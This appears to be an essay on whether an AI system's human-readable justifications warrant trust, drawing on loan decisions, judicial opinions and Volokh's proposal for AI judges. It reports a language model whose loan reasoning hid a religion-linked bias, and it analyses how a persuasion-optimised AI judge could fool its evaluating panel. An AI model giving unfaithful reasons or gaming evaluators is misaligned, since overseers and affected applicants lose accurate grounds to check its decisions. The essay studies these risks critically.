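# Human-readable justifications as a basis for trusting AI outputs

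## Trusting an output because of the reasons given for it

People who rely on an AI system often cannot verify its outputs themselves, because they lack the expertise or would have to redo the work. One proposal is to require the system to justify each output in terms that somebody can follow, and to accept the output only if the reasons hold up under inspection. Courts already work in roughly this way, since judges must write opinions that the parties and higher courts can examine. The checker is the person, program or institution that inspects the reasons. The checker infers from the reasons that the output is right, and the reliability of that inference depends heavily on how well the reasons indicate whether the output is right.

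A lender's system might refuse a loan and write that the applicant's income is too low. This is an ordinary reason to give. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sample refusal notices for lenders, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, include a checkbox for "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

One can ask whether that reason supports the refusal, and one can ask whether it produced the refusal. The first question turns on the applicant's finances and the lender's rules, the second on what happened inside the system, and neither answer settles the other. Suppose the lender requires a monthly income of 3,000 for a loan of this size. Then all four combinations can occur:

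| | Income led the system to refuse | Something else led the system to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The stated reason supports the refusal** | The applicant earns 2,400. The system compared this with the minimum and refused. | The applicant earns 2,400, but her postcode triggered the refusal, and the system would have refused her at any income. |
| **The stated reason does not support the refusal** | The applicant earns 4,200. The system misread the figure as 2,400 and refused on that basis. | The applicant earns 4,200. Her postcode triggered the refusal, and the sentence about income is simply false. |

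The applicant receives the same letter in all four cells. A checker with her payslip and the lender's rules can distinguish the top row from the bottom row. The documents in her file aren't enough to distinguish the left column from the right, so someone has to run the system again with a higher income and see whether it still refuses her (a counterfactual test), or look inside the system.

The lender's system might be a scoring formula with letter templates attached, or it might be a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next fragment and writes by predicting one fragment after another. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a toy example in which John has five apples and gives two to Jane. The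 model writes down the five, subtracts the two, and answers three.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues against reading a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer, because the model writes both by the same process and has no separate access to how the answer came about.

An experiment with real models produced a case like the one in the right-hand column of the table. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. Its reasoning discussed the debt-to-income ratio both times. In the rejection it called the ratio an insurmountable concern, and in the approval it said the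 applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor, so a checker who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it. Over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses brought religion into the reasoning. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that their machine-written variations may sometimes alter more than the attribute they target.

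### Justification, causal explanation and warranted trust

A justification consists of reasons offered to show that an output is correct or acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. A causal explanation describes what led the system to its output. The word "explanation" can mean either, which is one source of confusion in this literature. The distinction is familiar, however. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes, as typical of how AI researchers think, a survey passage saying that a justification "explains why a decision is a good one" and may or may not do so by explaining how the system made it.

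Regulators and lawyers do not all agree on whether the reasons given for a decision should explain what caused it or argue that it was right. US credit rules require a causal explanation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in a refusal notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted against her, so a notice can comply without containing any argument that the refusal was right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that European consumer credit law should instead provide the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, joined by an argument that the applicant and the supervisory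 bodies can follow. On that view, a technical account of how the model transformed the data is the wrong kind of explanation.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

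Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it approximates a more complicated process, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather know for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

Plausibility is also separate from what the rows of the loan table record. "Your income is too low" is equally plausible in all four cells to anyone who hasn't seen the payslip. An explanation can convince its reader without supporting the output, or support the output without describing its cause. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a related distinction between three claims that people make for a language model's account of a choice: that it predicts the choice, that it offers an intelligible rationale, and that it tracks why the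 choice occurred. Fluent, sensible text is evidence that the account offers an intelligible rationale, but it doesn't show whether the account tracks the cause.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties trust to risk. A person trusts a model when she believes that it will keep to some contract, explicit or implicit, and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. A loan officer who relies on a credit score, for example, runs the risk that the borrower defaults. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper proposes testing this by measuring people's trust before and after making the model worse or better. Trust that comes from a polished interface will not change, so it is unwarranted even if the model is good.

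Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues say that an explanation earns trust when the user understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches what the user already considers sound reasoning. A layperson faced with an expert task may not meet the second condition, however simple the model is. They distinguish this kind of trust from trust based on past performance, such as a patient's trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The first condition requires a faithful explanation, while the argument for relying on justifications is meant to require less.

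### The argument and where the objections enter

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The system can give reasons for its output in terms that the checker can follow.
2. The checker can tell good reasons from bad ones.
3. The check covers what matters about the output.
4. Passing the check is therefore evidence that the output is right.

These steps don't refer to how the system arrived at its output, which is much of their appeal. A mathematical proof, for example, is just as valid if its author dreamt it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend something similar for language models, which is to treat their self-explanations as arguments for a human to evaluate. A model might give evidence for and against several candidate diagnoses, for instance, and leave the decision to the doctor. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two pieces of advice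 are in tension, and one has to choose between them at premise 3.

Premise 1 fails if a good output has no reasons that a person could understand. A model may predict loan defaults well from thousands of weak signals, none of which is a reason by itself. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off. The full model and its training data would arguably explain a decision completely, but no one could comprehend them, and an explanation that people can comprehend will be only approximately correct. A lender who insists on short reasons from such a model must either accept approximations or switch to a model that actually uses only a few factors.

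Premise 2 is open to the objection that a justification can be convincing and still be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which readers found a model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was incorrect. The risk of being misled depends largely on the reader. Technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may persuade a lay reader even when a doctor would spot the flaw in the reasoning. The objection is stronger if developers train a system on its readers' approval, because that training rewards convincing reasons whether or not they are correct.

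Unfaithfulness undermines premise 3, but how much that matters depends on what the checker wants to know. A checker who only wants to know whether the applicant falls below the lender's minimum can look at her payslip and ignore the postcode. But checking the sentence about income does not show whether the lender discriminated or what the system will do with the next applicant. Unfaithfulness also matters to the applicant herself, who in the right-hand column may believe the letter, find a better-paid job, apply again from the same address and be refused again.

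The religion example shows a less obvious way for premise 3 to fail. Each of the two letters gives a true figure and a defensible view of it, but in the model's text, the same ratio counts heavily for one applicant and lightly for the other. A checker who reads the letters one at a time has no chance to notice this inconsistency.

### What a passed check is worth

"Evidence" in the fourth step can mean a lot or almost nothing. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

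posterior odds = prior odds × P(accepted if correct) / P(accepted if wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that the output is right before anyone reads the reasons, and the posterior odds are the odds that it is right once the checker has accepted the reasons. The fraction is the rate at which the checker accepts justifications of correct outputs, divided by the rate at which the checker accepts justifications of wrong ones.

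Take a system that is right 80% of the time, which means prior odds of 4 to 1. If the checker accepts 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, the fraction is 1.5, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability that an accepted output is right is about 86%. If the checker accepts 85% of wrong outputs instead, the fraction falls to about 1.06 and the probability is about 81%. If the checker never accepts a wrong output, acceptance gives certainty. The same figures for 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct:

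| The checker accepts | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are right | Rejected outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct, 60% of wrong | 720 | 120 | 86% | 50% |
| 90% of correct, 85% of wrong | 720 | 170 | 81% | 73% |
| 90% of correct, 0% of wrong | 720 | 0 | 100% | 29% |

The checker in the second row accepts 90% of correct outputs, but the check raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct by only one percentage point. The gain depends heavily on how rarely wrong outputs pass. To raise that share from 80% to 99% while still accepting 90% of correct outputs, the checker could accept no more than about 3.6% of wrong ones. The system's accuracy before checking also matters. If the system is right only half the time, 60% of the outputs accepted by the check in the first row will be correct.

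Making justifications more persuasive may not make accepted outputs any more reliable. Suppose a developer improves the writing, and checkers now accept 90% of correct outputs instead of 60%, and 60% of wrong outputs instead of 40%. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is still 1.5, so an accepted output is as likely to be correct as before. But if 200 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, 120 wrong ones now pass, up from 80. If acceptance does not depend on correctness at all, the ratio is 1, and the checker's confidence is what Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues would call unwarranted trust.

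The formula does not include faithfulness. A thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates this. A system highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting is meaningless as an account of the model's reasoning, yet users who trust the sensible-looking highlights will do very well. Jacovi and Goldberg present this as a warning against inferring faithfulness from users' success. One can equally read it as a point in favour of justifications, because a correlation between good-looking reasons and correct answers is enough for deciding whether to accept an answer.

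The formula works for any proposition, so one can replace "this decision is correct" with "religion played no part in this decision". Suppose a checker rejects every letter that brings religion into the reasoning and accepts the rest. Using the 12.4% that Arcuschin and colleagues found, and treating every flipped decision as one in which religion counted, the checker would still accept about 88% of the affected letters. Even if it accepted every unaffected letter, the fraction would be about 1.14, and a prior of 80% would rise only to about 82%. This is a rough calculation on one model and one attribute, but it suggests that the same letter can be decent evidence about the applicant's finances and very poor evidence about the cause of the refusal.

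The two acceptance rates also depend on the checker, the system giving the reasons and the kind of task, even when the wording of the reasons is the same. They can shift when developers retrain the system. To estimate them, somebody needs a set of outputs whose correctness they can establish without relying on the justifications.

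## Written judicial opinions and the argument drawn from them

Courts rarely have a set of past decisions that anyone can independently confirm were correct. No later discovery will settle whether a landlord acted reasonably, for example. Nobody can observe the judge's thinking either, so the parties and the public have to rely on the written opinion and on what other people can do with it.

### How a written opinion earns trust

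Suppose a tenant sues for her deposit, which her landlord kept because of scratches on the floor. The judge is inclined to rule for the tenant and begins to write that the scratches are ordinary wear. But the photographs in the file show deep gouges, which make that sentence hard to defend, so he has to find another ground or change his mind. Writing doesn't always help like this. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that having to explain a decision can affect the decision-maker's choices for better or worse.

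Suppose the judge settles on another reason, that the landlord made no inventory when the tenancy began and so cannot prove that this tenant did the damage. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer observes that a reason for a decision is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes the passage. If a landlord whom the judge likes comes to court next month without an inventory, the judge must rule against him too or explain in writing why his case is different. Other judges may also have to follow the rule. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) describes a judge's reasons as information for later decision-makers who use the case as precedent.

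The opinion also lets the landlord respond to the judge's reasoning. If page 40 of the file does contain an inventory, the landlord can point to it. With only an order to pay, the landlord would have to guess what mistake the judge had made. A higher court can check whether the file contains an inventory and whether the law puts the burden of proof on landlords. It can do both without knowing the judge's motives. Members of the public can read the opinion too, so other landlords can learn to make inventories and a journalist can compare the ruling with the judge's earlier ones.

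Drafting an opinion and committing to a rule affect the judge, who has to notice the gouges and stand by what he said about inventories. The landlord's reply, the appeal and public criticism respond to the text, and they could work even if somebody else had written it. An AI system that writes opinions can therefore gain the benefits of outside scrutiny with fairly little effort, provided that somebody reads the opinions. It is harder to say what happens to the benefits that depend on how writing affects the author.

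Written opinions do not guarantee correct rulings, even from human judges. The right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a reasoned judgment. This requires a court to address the arguments that could decide the case, but a court can do that and still give wrong reasons.

### Four purposes of giving reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues list four purposes that reasons serve in law:

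1. **Better and more just decisions.** A person who will have to give reasons decides more slowly and carefully, and looks for a result that she can defend.
2. **Due process.** The person affected can contest the decision, judge the chances of an appeal and rely on a record of what the decision-maker said.
3. **Human agency.** Reasons treat the person affected as someone whom officials may not simply order about. This holds even for a supreme court's ruling, which she can criticise but not appeal. Giving reasons also expresses the decision-maker's own agency.
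4. **Authority.** Reasons make the decision-maker look legitimate and accountable and tell others how to behave, so people accept the decision more readily.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations offered to the users of AI systems fail at the first three purposes and do very well at the fourth. The need to explain a decision does not slow an algorithm down, and the opinions of colleagues do not influence it. Due process suffers because the usual explanation techniques only approximate how the model works, often in charts that a layperson cannot read. The company that supplies the explanation may also have little interest in helping a customer overturn its decision. Agency suffers because a human no longer makes the decision, and they doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. They think explanations still confer authority, because a fluent explanation makes people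 accept a decision whether or not it is a good one. They fear that companies will use explanations to manipulate people, and that in some cases a right to an explanation could do users more harm than good.

The first objection fits a scoring model with a separate explanation tool, because the tool's output cannot alter the score. It fits a language model less well, because if the model writes its reasons before its answer, each part of the text becomes input for the next. Writing the reasons could therefore change the answer, much as the photographs changed the judge's mind. Whether it does is an empirical question.

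Written reasons also answer part of the due process objection. A landlord who is told "there was no inventory" can dispute that claim more directly than he could dispute a bar chart. But if the missing inventory played no part in the computation, he may produce the inventory and lose again, just as the loan applicant could find a better-paid job and be refused again.

Law does not always rely on stated reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that jurors give none, and that the legal system limits their judgment in other ways, such as through deliberation.

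### Volokh's case for AI judges

Law professor Eugene Volokh makes the boldest use of the analogy. In *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), he imagines software that can write legal briefs as well as human lawyers, and argues that anyone who accepts this software has little reason to reject an AI judge. He concedes that the software might never exist, that the United States would have to amend its constitutions to let it serve as a judge, and that it would need adequate protection against hacking.

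Volokh's starting principle is to evaluate the output, not the method. He imagines two designs. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and applies them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, which is nothing like following rules in the ordinary sense. Volokh would appoint Robby if its opinions persuaded readers who expect opinions to be consistent with the law more often than Hal's did.

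He then argues that the program's output has to be as good as that of the humans it would replace. He calls his procedure the Modified John Henry Test, or Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers each carry out the same ten tasks. Where nobody can measure the results objectively, a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing which came from the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, but the standard would be lower for a trial court.

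For questions of law, the panel's criterion is persuasion. Volokh gets from a brief-writer to a judge by having the program write an opinion for every possible result and then choose among them. He gives a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

choose the result r in R for which P(M(r)) is highest, and publish M(r)

R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P is how persuasive a given group of readers would find that opinion. In the deposit case, the program might write one opinion for the tenant, one for the landlord and one that splits the money. If it predicts scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the tenant wins. A brief-writer lacks only the component that compares opinions.

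Volokh defends persuasion as a standard for evaluating a judge on the ground that people disagree about which rulings are correct, and that a single reader may find several results defensible. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion convinced her that its result is legally right, by whatever standard she uses. He distinguishes this from admiring how well an argument is crafted, which a reader can do without accepting its conclusion. He argues that an evaluator who keeps agreeing with the judge's results can hardly complain that the judge is bad at judging.

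He drops the criterion for questions of fact. A program that decides which witness is lying has to be accurate, so he would test it on recorded testimony for which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later. He admits that such cases are not entirely representative, since many factual disputes are never resolved with certainty.

The last principle is promotion. An AI system would start by drafting opinions for human judges, and if they almost never had to correct its drafts, it could begin to decide cases itself. Volokh compares this to a law firm that reviews an associate's every brief until it makes her a partner. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe a similar practice in hospitals, where newly graduated doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues but stop once they are experienced, because they are then less likely to make errors and their time is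 more valuable.

Once an AI is promoted to judge, a human judge no longer reads each draft and decides whether to reject it. Trust in a particular ruling then rests mainly on how the panel evaluated earlier opinions, which makes it closer to trust in a track record. Volokh nevertheless expects AI judges to write more than human judges, who often issue one-line decisions. People accept those decisions partly because they know something of the judge's character or trust in the judge's oath. An AI judge offers neither, and Volokh writes that "their written justifications are all that can make us accept their decisions." He considers this an advantage because a detailed opinion gives readers reasoning to examine, which a bare ruling does not.

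That sentence overstates his case. His AI judge's results on the Henry Test and on separate tests for prejudice would also count in its favor.

### Sincerity

Volokh argues that an AI judge should give reasons that support its result. He says outright that the program's task is "not to write a true account of why the result was reached."

One of his reasons is that a true account might be useless. If the program is a neural network, the account would be a series of mathematical transformations that mean nothing to the parties. Another is that human judges, too, often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness over another, so they react first and then look for a persuasive explanation. His impression is that most judges decline to answer when asked why they decided a particular case as they did.

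He agrees that people rightly condemn some insincerity, such as when a judge rules to please the voters but justifies the ruling with legal arguments. But he thinks this judge is at fault for acting on something other than her real views, and an AI judge has no real views. It also has no career to advance, unless it develops desires that nobody programmed.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz say that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. In a footnote on their paper, Volokh agrees that AI judges should explain their decisions, but he means explanations that persuade readers the decisions are sound. He accepts that these explanations might not match the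 program's internal reasons.

His design guarantees a mismatch between the stated reasons and the true one, because the true reason for every ruling would be that its opinion had the highest predicted score. The missing inventory matters only insofar as it raises the score. Next month the program might write an elegant opinion for a landlord who has no inventory, based on some other ground that scores higher. Schauer's commitment would then hold only if the readers, or the component that predicts their reactions, marked opinions down for inconsistency with earlier ones. Readers who take opinions one at a time will not do that. Read one at a time, the loan letters that treated the same debt ratio as disqualifying for one applicant and tolerable for another would also have passed.

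Volokh proposes a partial remedy as a safeguard against prejudice. Somebody periodically gives the program the same case twice, changing only a witness's demographic attributes, and makes it forget the first version before it sees the second. He notes that nobody can reliably run this counterfactual test on a human judge. If the results differ, the program has to explain the difference, and its developers alter it if the explanation doesn't persuade the evaluators. A program that discriminates would therefore go uncorrected if it could explain the disparity persuasively. It would be safer to treat an unexplained difference as evidence about its cause, and to require more than a good argument before accepting it.

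### The worry about manipulation

An opinion can persuade a panel by misleading it. Volokh replies that the evaluators would be retired judges with decades of experience resisting trained persuaders, who would probably recognise improper appeals to emotion. He adds that if they do find an argument persuasive, they have accepted its reasoning, and asks what more anyone could reasonably want from the drafter of an opinion.

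The first half of this answer is a claim about people that experiments could support or undermine. The second half means that the test cannot detect successful manipulation, because a panel fooled by an opinion returns the same verdict as a panel rightly convinced by it.

A hypothetical example shows how an AI judge could pass the Henry Test while deciding more cases wrongly than human judges do. Suppose human judges decide 85% of cases correctly, and the panel accepts 90% of their correct opinions and 40% of their wrong ones, or 82.5% overall. An AI judge decides only 75% of cases correctly, but it writes so well that the panel accepts 65% of its wrong opinions as well as 90% of its correct ones. The panel accepts about 83.8% of the AI's opinions overall, so the AI passes.

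Volokh could reply that "correctly" here means only what competent evaluators conclude. That may be fair for a close question about reasonableness. It is much less convincing for an opinion that misquotes the lease or omits a binding precedent, because the evaluators themselves would change their verdict if somebody showed them the error.

The test therefore relies on three assumptions about the panel. Its members must have the time and the documents to check what an opinion leaves out. Their experience with human advocates must also help them judge a program that picks, from many drafts, the one most likely to persuade them, since that selection favours errors readers tend to miss as much as it favours sound arguments. Finally, they must be at least as likely to catch a wrong opinion from the program as one from a human judge.

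Legal materials make the panel's task harder. Schauer's book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* recounts Karl Llewellyn's mockery of the canons of construction, the maxims that courts use to interpret statutes. If there are so many canons that a judge can nearly always find one for either side, citing one does little to show which side is right. Similarly, if a skilled writer can produce a respectable opinion for the tenant and another for the landlord, each opinion is weaker evidence than it seems when read alone. Showing the panel the rejected opinions too might help, and Volokh's design would produce them anyway.

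Volokh concedes much of this, including that evaluators have hidden biases and fall for fallacies. He says that on questions that depend on predicting what a new legal rule will do, a program's success might simply reflect the panel's errors of prediction. He also notes that if AI systems displace human lawyers, there may one day be no retired judges left to serve. His defence is that people who choose human judges have the same weaknesses, and that he knows of no better measure. But the weaknesses need not affect both candidates equally, as the invented figures show.

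### Where courts and AI systems differ

**Opposing parties.** In court, the landlord's lawyer has a strong motive to find the flaw in the tenant's case. Someone who asks an AI system for advice usually reads its reasons without such help. Volokh thinks that AI judges might make brief-writers unnecessary, since the program could read the evidence and the law itself. He gives two possible reasons to keep them: a brief-writer with a different design might raise points that the judge had missed, and litigants may have a right to be heard whether or not it helps. Removing brief-writers would remove the participants with the best reason to look for mistakes. Developers could have a second AI system argue the other side, but this helps only if it finds things that the first overlooks and the checker can follow the exchange.

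**Appeal.** AI systems have no built-in appeal, but one is easy to add by rerunning the case or sending the opinion to another model or to a person. Making the review independent is harder. Volokh wonders why anyone would have a program review a decision made by much the same program. In discussing juries, he suggests having several separately designed programs vote, as engineers do when a fault in a single design would be too dangerous. An appeal also needs a reviewer with the power to reverse the result, which a second opinion on a user's screen does not have.

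Caputo compares precedent to training data: a judge and a language model both find patterns in past material and extend them to a new case. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the binding force of precedent, which Schauer's point depends on. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions with which they disagree. Training data make some outputs more likely than others, but no single past output binds the model in that way. An opinion that a model writes today doesn't even affect its next one unless somebody supplies the opinion to the model or trains the model on it. Developers could store past opinions and test new rulings against them. If they also replaced the program every three years, as Volokh suggests, they would have to hold the new version to the old one's commitments. Volokh expects AI decision-makers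 to be more consistent than juries, which differ from one case to the next. That is plausible for a single program but needs testing, since a small change in wording may change the result.

**Personal accountability.** A judge signs her opinion, and a bad opinion can damage her reputation or lead to a reversal. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that much of the value of reason-giving comes from this pressure, which an AI system does not feel. Volokh replies that oaths and personal honour are only means to fair results, and that a program is also free of the fear, friendship and ambition that distort human judgment. Both points seem right. People can make somebody else answerable for the program, such as its developer or the court that adopted it, and give them the duty to investigate errors and the power to withdraw the program.

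That duty would have to be heavier than a single judge's, because one program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction. Volokh worries that if litigants could run the program themselves, they could try thousands of versions of a case until they found wording that exploited a glitch.

Lawyers and judges have similar training, so a reader can fill in what an opinion leaves out. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, doubt that an AI judge could truly follow rules, because it has had no childhood and does not share the social history that gives legal rules their meaning. Volokh answers that it is enough if expert readers find its opinions consistent with the rules. An AI system can learn the vocabulary and conventions of legal writing from texts, and his answer is good for the cases on which the panel tested it.

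Readers also use the background they share with a human judge to guess at what they have not seen. If she writes sensibly about the inventory, they assume that she read the rest of the file roughly as they would have. Volokh acknowledges that people know the sorts of mistakes human judges make and expect most of those mistakes to have modest effects, while an AI judge's ruling might depend on a particular phrase in a party's submission. Developers can search for such phrases by rewording cases and running them again. But a landlord who has only the opinion cannot tell from its quality whether the program would have ruled differently if his lawyer had written "marks" instead of "scratches".

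## Stated and actual reasons in law

Lawyers have long doubted that judicial opinions show how judges decide cases. In the 1920s and 1930s the American legal realists, a loose group of judges and scholars that included Karl Llewellyn, argued that judges often reach a result on other grounds and then look for law to support it. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted doing this in a 1929 article. He wrote that he studied the material, brooded over the case and waited for a hunch about the right result, then worked out the legal reasoning for the opinion.

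The realists' criticism can apply even to sincere judges. A law firm's essay, Kancelaria Skarbiec's *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, describes how, as a judge starts to favor a result, the evidence for it grows vivid and the rest fades, until the outcome of a close case feels inevitable. Such a judge writes sincerely but knows little more than her readers about what caused her decision. Her hunch may still be good, especially after twenty years on the bench, but the realists' point is about what readers can learn from her opinion.

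### What moved the judges

Researchers can test whether judges' stated reasons are their actual ones by giving comparable judges versions of a case that differ in one respect. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, reports such a test with 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges estimated the damages for a man who had lost the use of his legs in a truck accident. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case, which claimed that the damages fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. The motion was plainly meritless, but the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the others. A written opinion would be unlikely to cite such a motion as a reason for a lower award.

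Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understandable issue of law. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. Law professors they surveyed expected the precedent to matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the decision against the two defendants at rates that differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons focused on the precedent and on other legal and policy considerations, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

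If that gap is in percentage points, it implies that at least 45% of such judges would have voted differently with the other defendant's file. If fewer were sensitive to the defendant, swapping him could not have changed the rate that much. But only about eight judges saw each version of the case, so the true figure could be much smaller.

The experiment also can't show which judges the defendant's characteristics swayed. Some judges would have upheld the decision in either version, and their opinions looked like everyone else's. None of the opinions mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so this silence was equally likely whether or not those characteristics had influenced the judge. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, which means the silence provides no evidence either way.

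The judges' omission of the defendant's characteristics is stronger evidence for the realists than their attention to the precedent. A judge can discuss a weak precedent at length and reasonably decline to follow it, and her opinion would then be accurate even though the precedent did not change her decision.

Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a larger experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge decided an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. A computer logged which documents the judge used and randomly assigned a precedent, a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant, and a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. Precedent had a barely detectable effect. Spamann et al. estimate that this effect was smaller than those of the defendant's attributes and the anchors, and they can rule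 out that it was much larger. The judges' written reasons differed from country to country, but not between common law countries, where precedent formally binds judges, and civil law countries, where it usually doesn't.

The effect of sympathy does not appear in every experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Perhaps sympathy had no visible effect because a motorist's character arouses weaker feelings than a war criminal's. The experiments support the claim that law explains less of judges' decisions than their opinions suggest, but they provide much weaker evidence about what explains the rest.

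Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In surveys, most had said that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) tested this in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* with an experiment that resembled real judicial work. They found that precedent seemed to influence the decisions significantly. The judges spent more time reading prior cases than statutes and typically opened the cases first, but they rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

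That finding fits poorly with the tiny effect of precedent in the seven-country study. If it is right, American judges wrote about a precedent that hardly influenced their decisions, while Chinese judges left out one that influenced theirs. In both countries, the written reasons followed the rules about what an opinion may contain. A judge who learns those rules well can write a proper opinion regardless of what led her to the result.

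*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments with sitting Chinese judges. The experiments first confirmed that factors outside the law can influence decisions, then found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. A reader who checks only whether the technique is legitimate will usually find that it is, so this check can miss the bias.

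### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

A judge who drafts her reasons before deciding may discover that her first inclination was wrong, as the judge in the deposit case did because of the photographs of the gouged floor. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this with Chinese judges, using a stimulus that made them feel negatively about a defendant. The stimulus had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding than on those who went straight to the decision.

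Liu found a similar improvement when he merely made judges deliberate for a while, so the benefit may come more from the time spent thinking than from the writing. In another study, he had judges delegate the writing, as many judges do when law clerks draft their opinions, and found that this reinforced the bias.

A court in Shenzhen uses a procedure similar to the one in the third study. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025), judges there make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text. Liu and Li expect this to be typical of how judges will use such models. If the model readily complies, it will give the judge a polished argument for whatever she first decided. This risk is an inference from the 2018 experiment, which did not involve a language model, but the court could reduce it by also asking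 for the best argument against the decision.

Having to give reasons might also change how strictly a decision-maker follows the law. Suppose a tenant misses a deadline by a day because she was in hospital. A judge who must explain his decision may feel bound to enforce the deadline, or explaining may help him find a principled exception. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four pre-registered experiments on such conflicts between a formal rule and the fairness of the case. It also examines how an earlier exception affects a later case in which the rule and fairness agree, and whether giving reasons alters that effect. In later work, Katz and Zamir compared people with language models and found that requiring reasons affected people but had little effect on the models.

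### Language models in the judges' place

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the war crimes appeal experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its responses with those of the federal judges (31, by the paper's count) and law students who had taken part earlier. Like the students, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges had done the opposite.

The comparison with students comes from *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), which reports on 91 students at elite US law schools. The students' written reasons and the documents they chose to read also differed from the judges'. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules without regard to whether the result seems fair.

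Researchers tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote and the researchers lightly edited, reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

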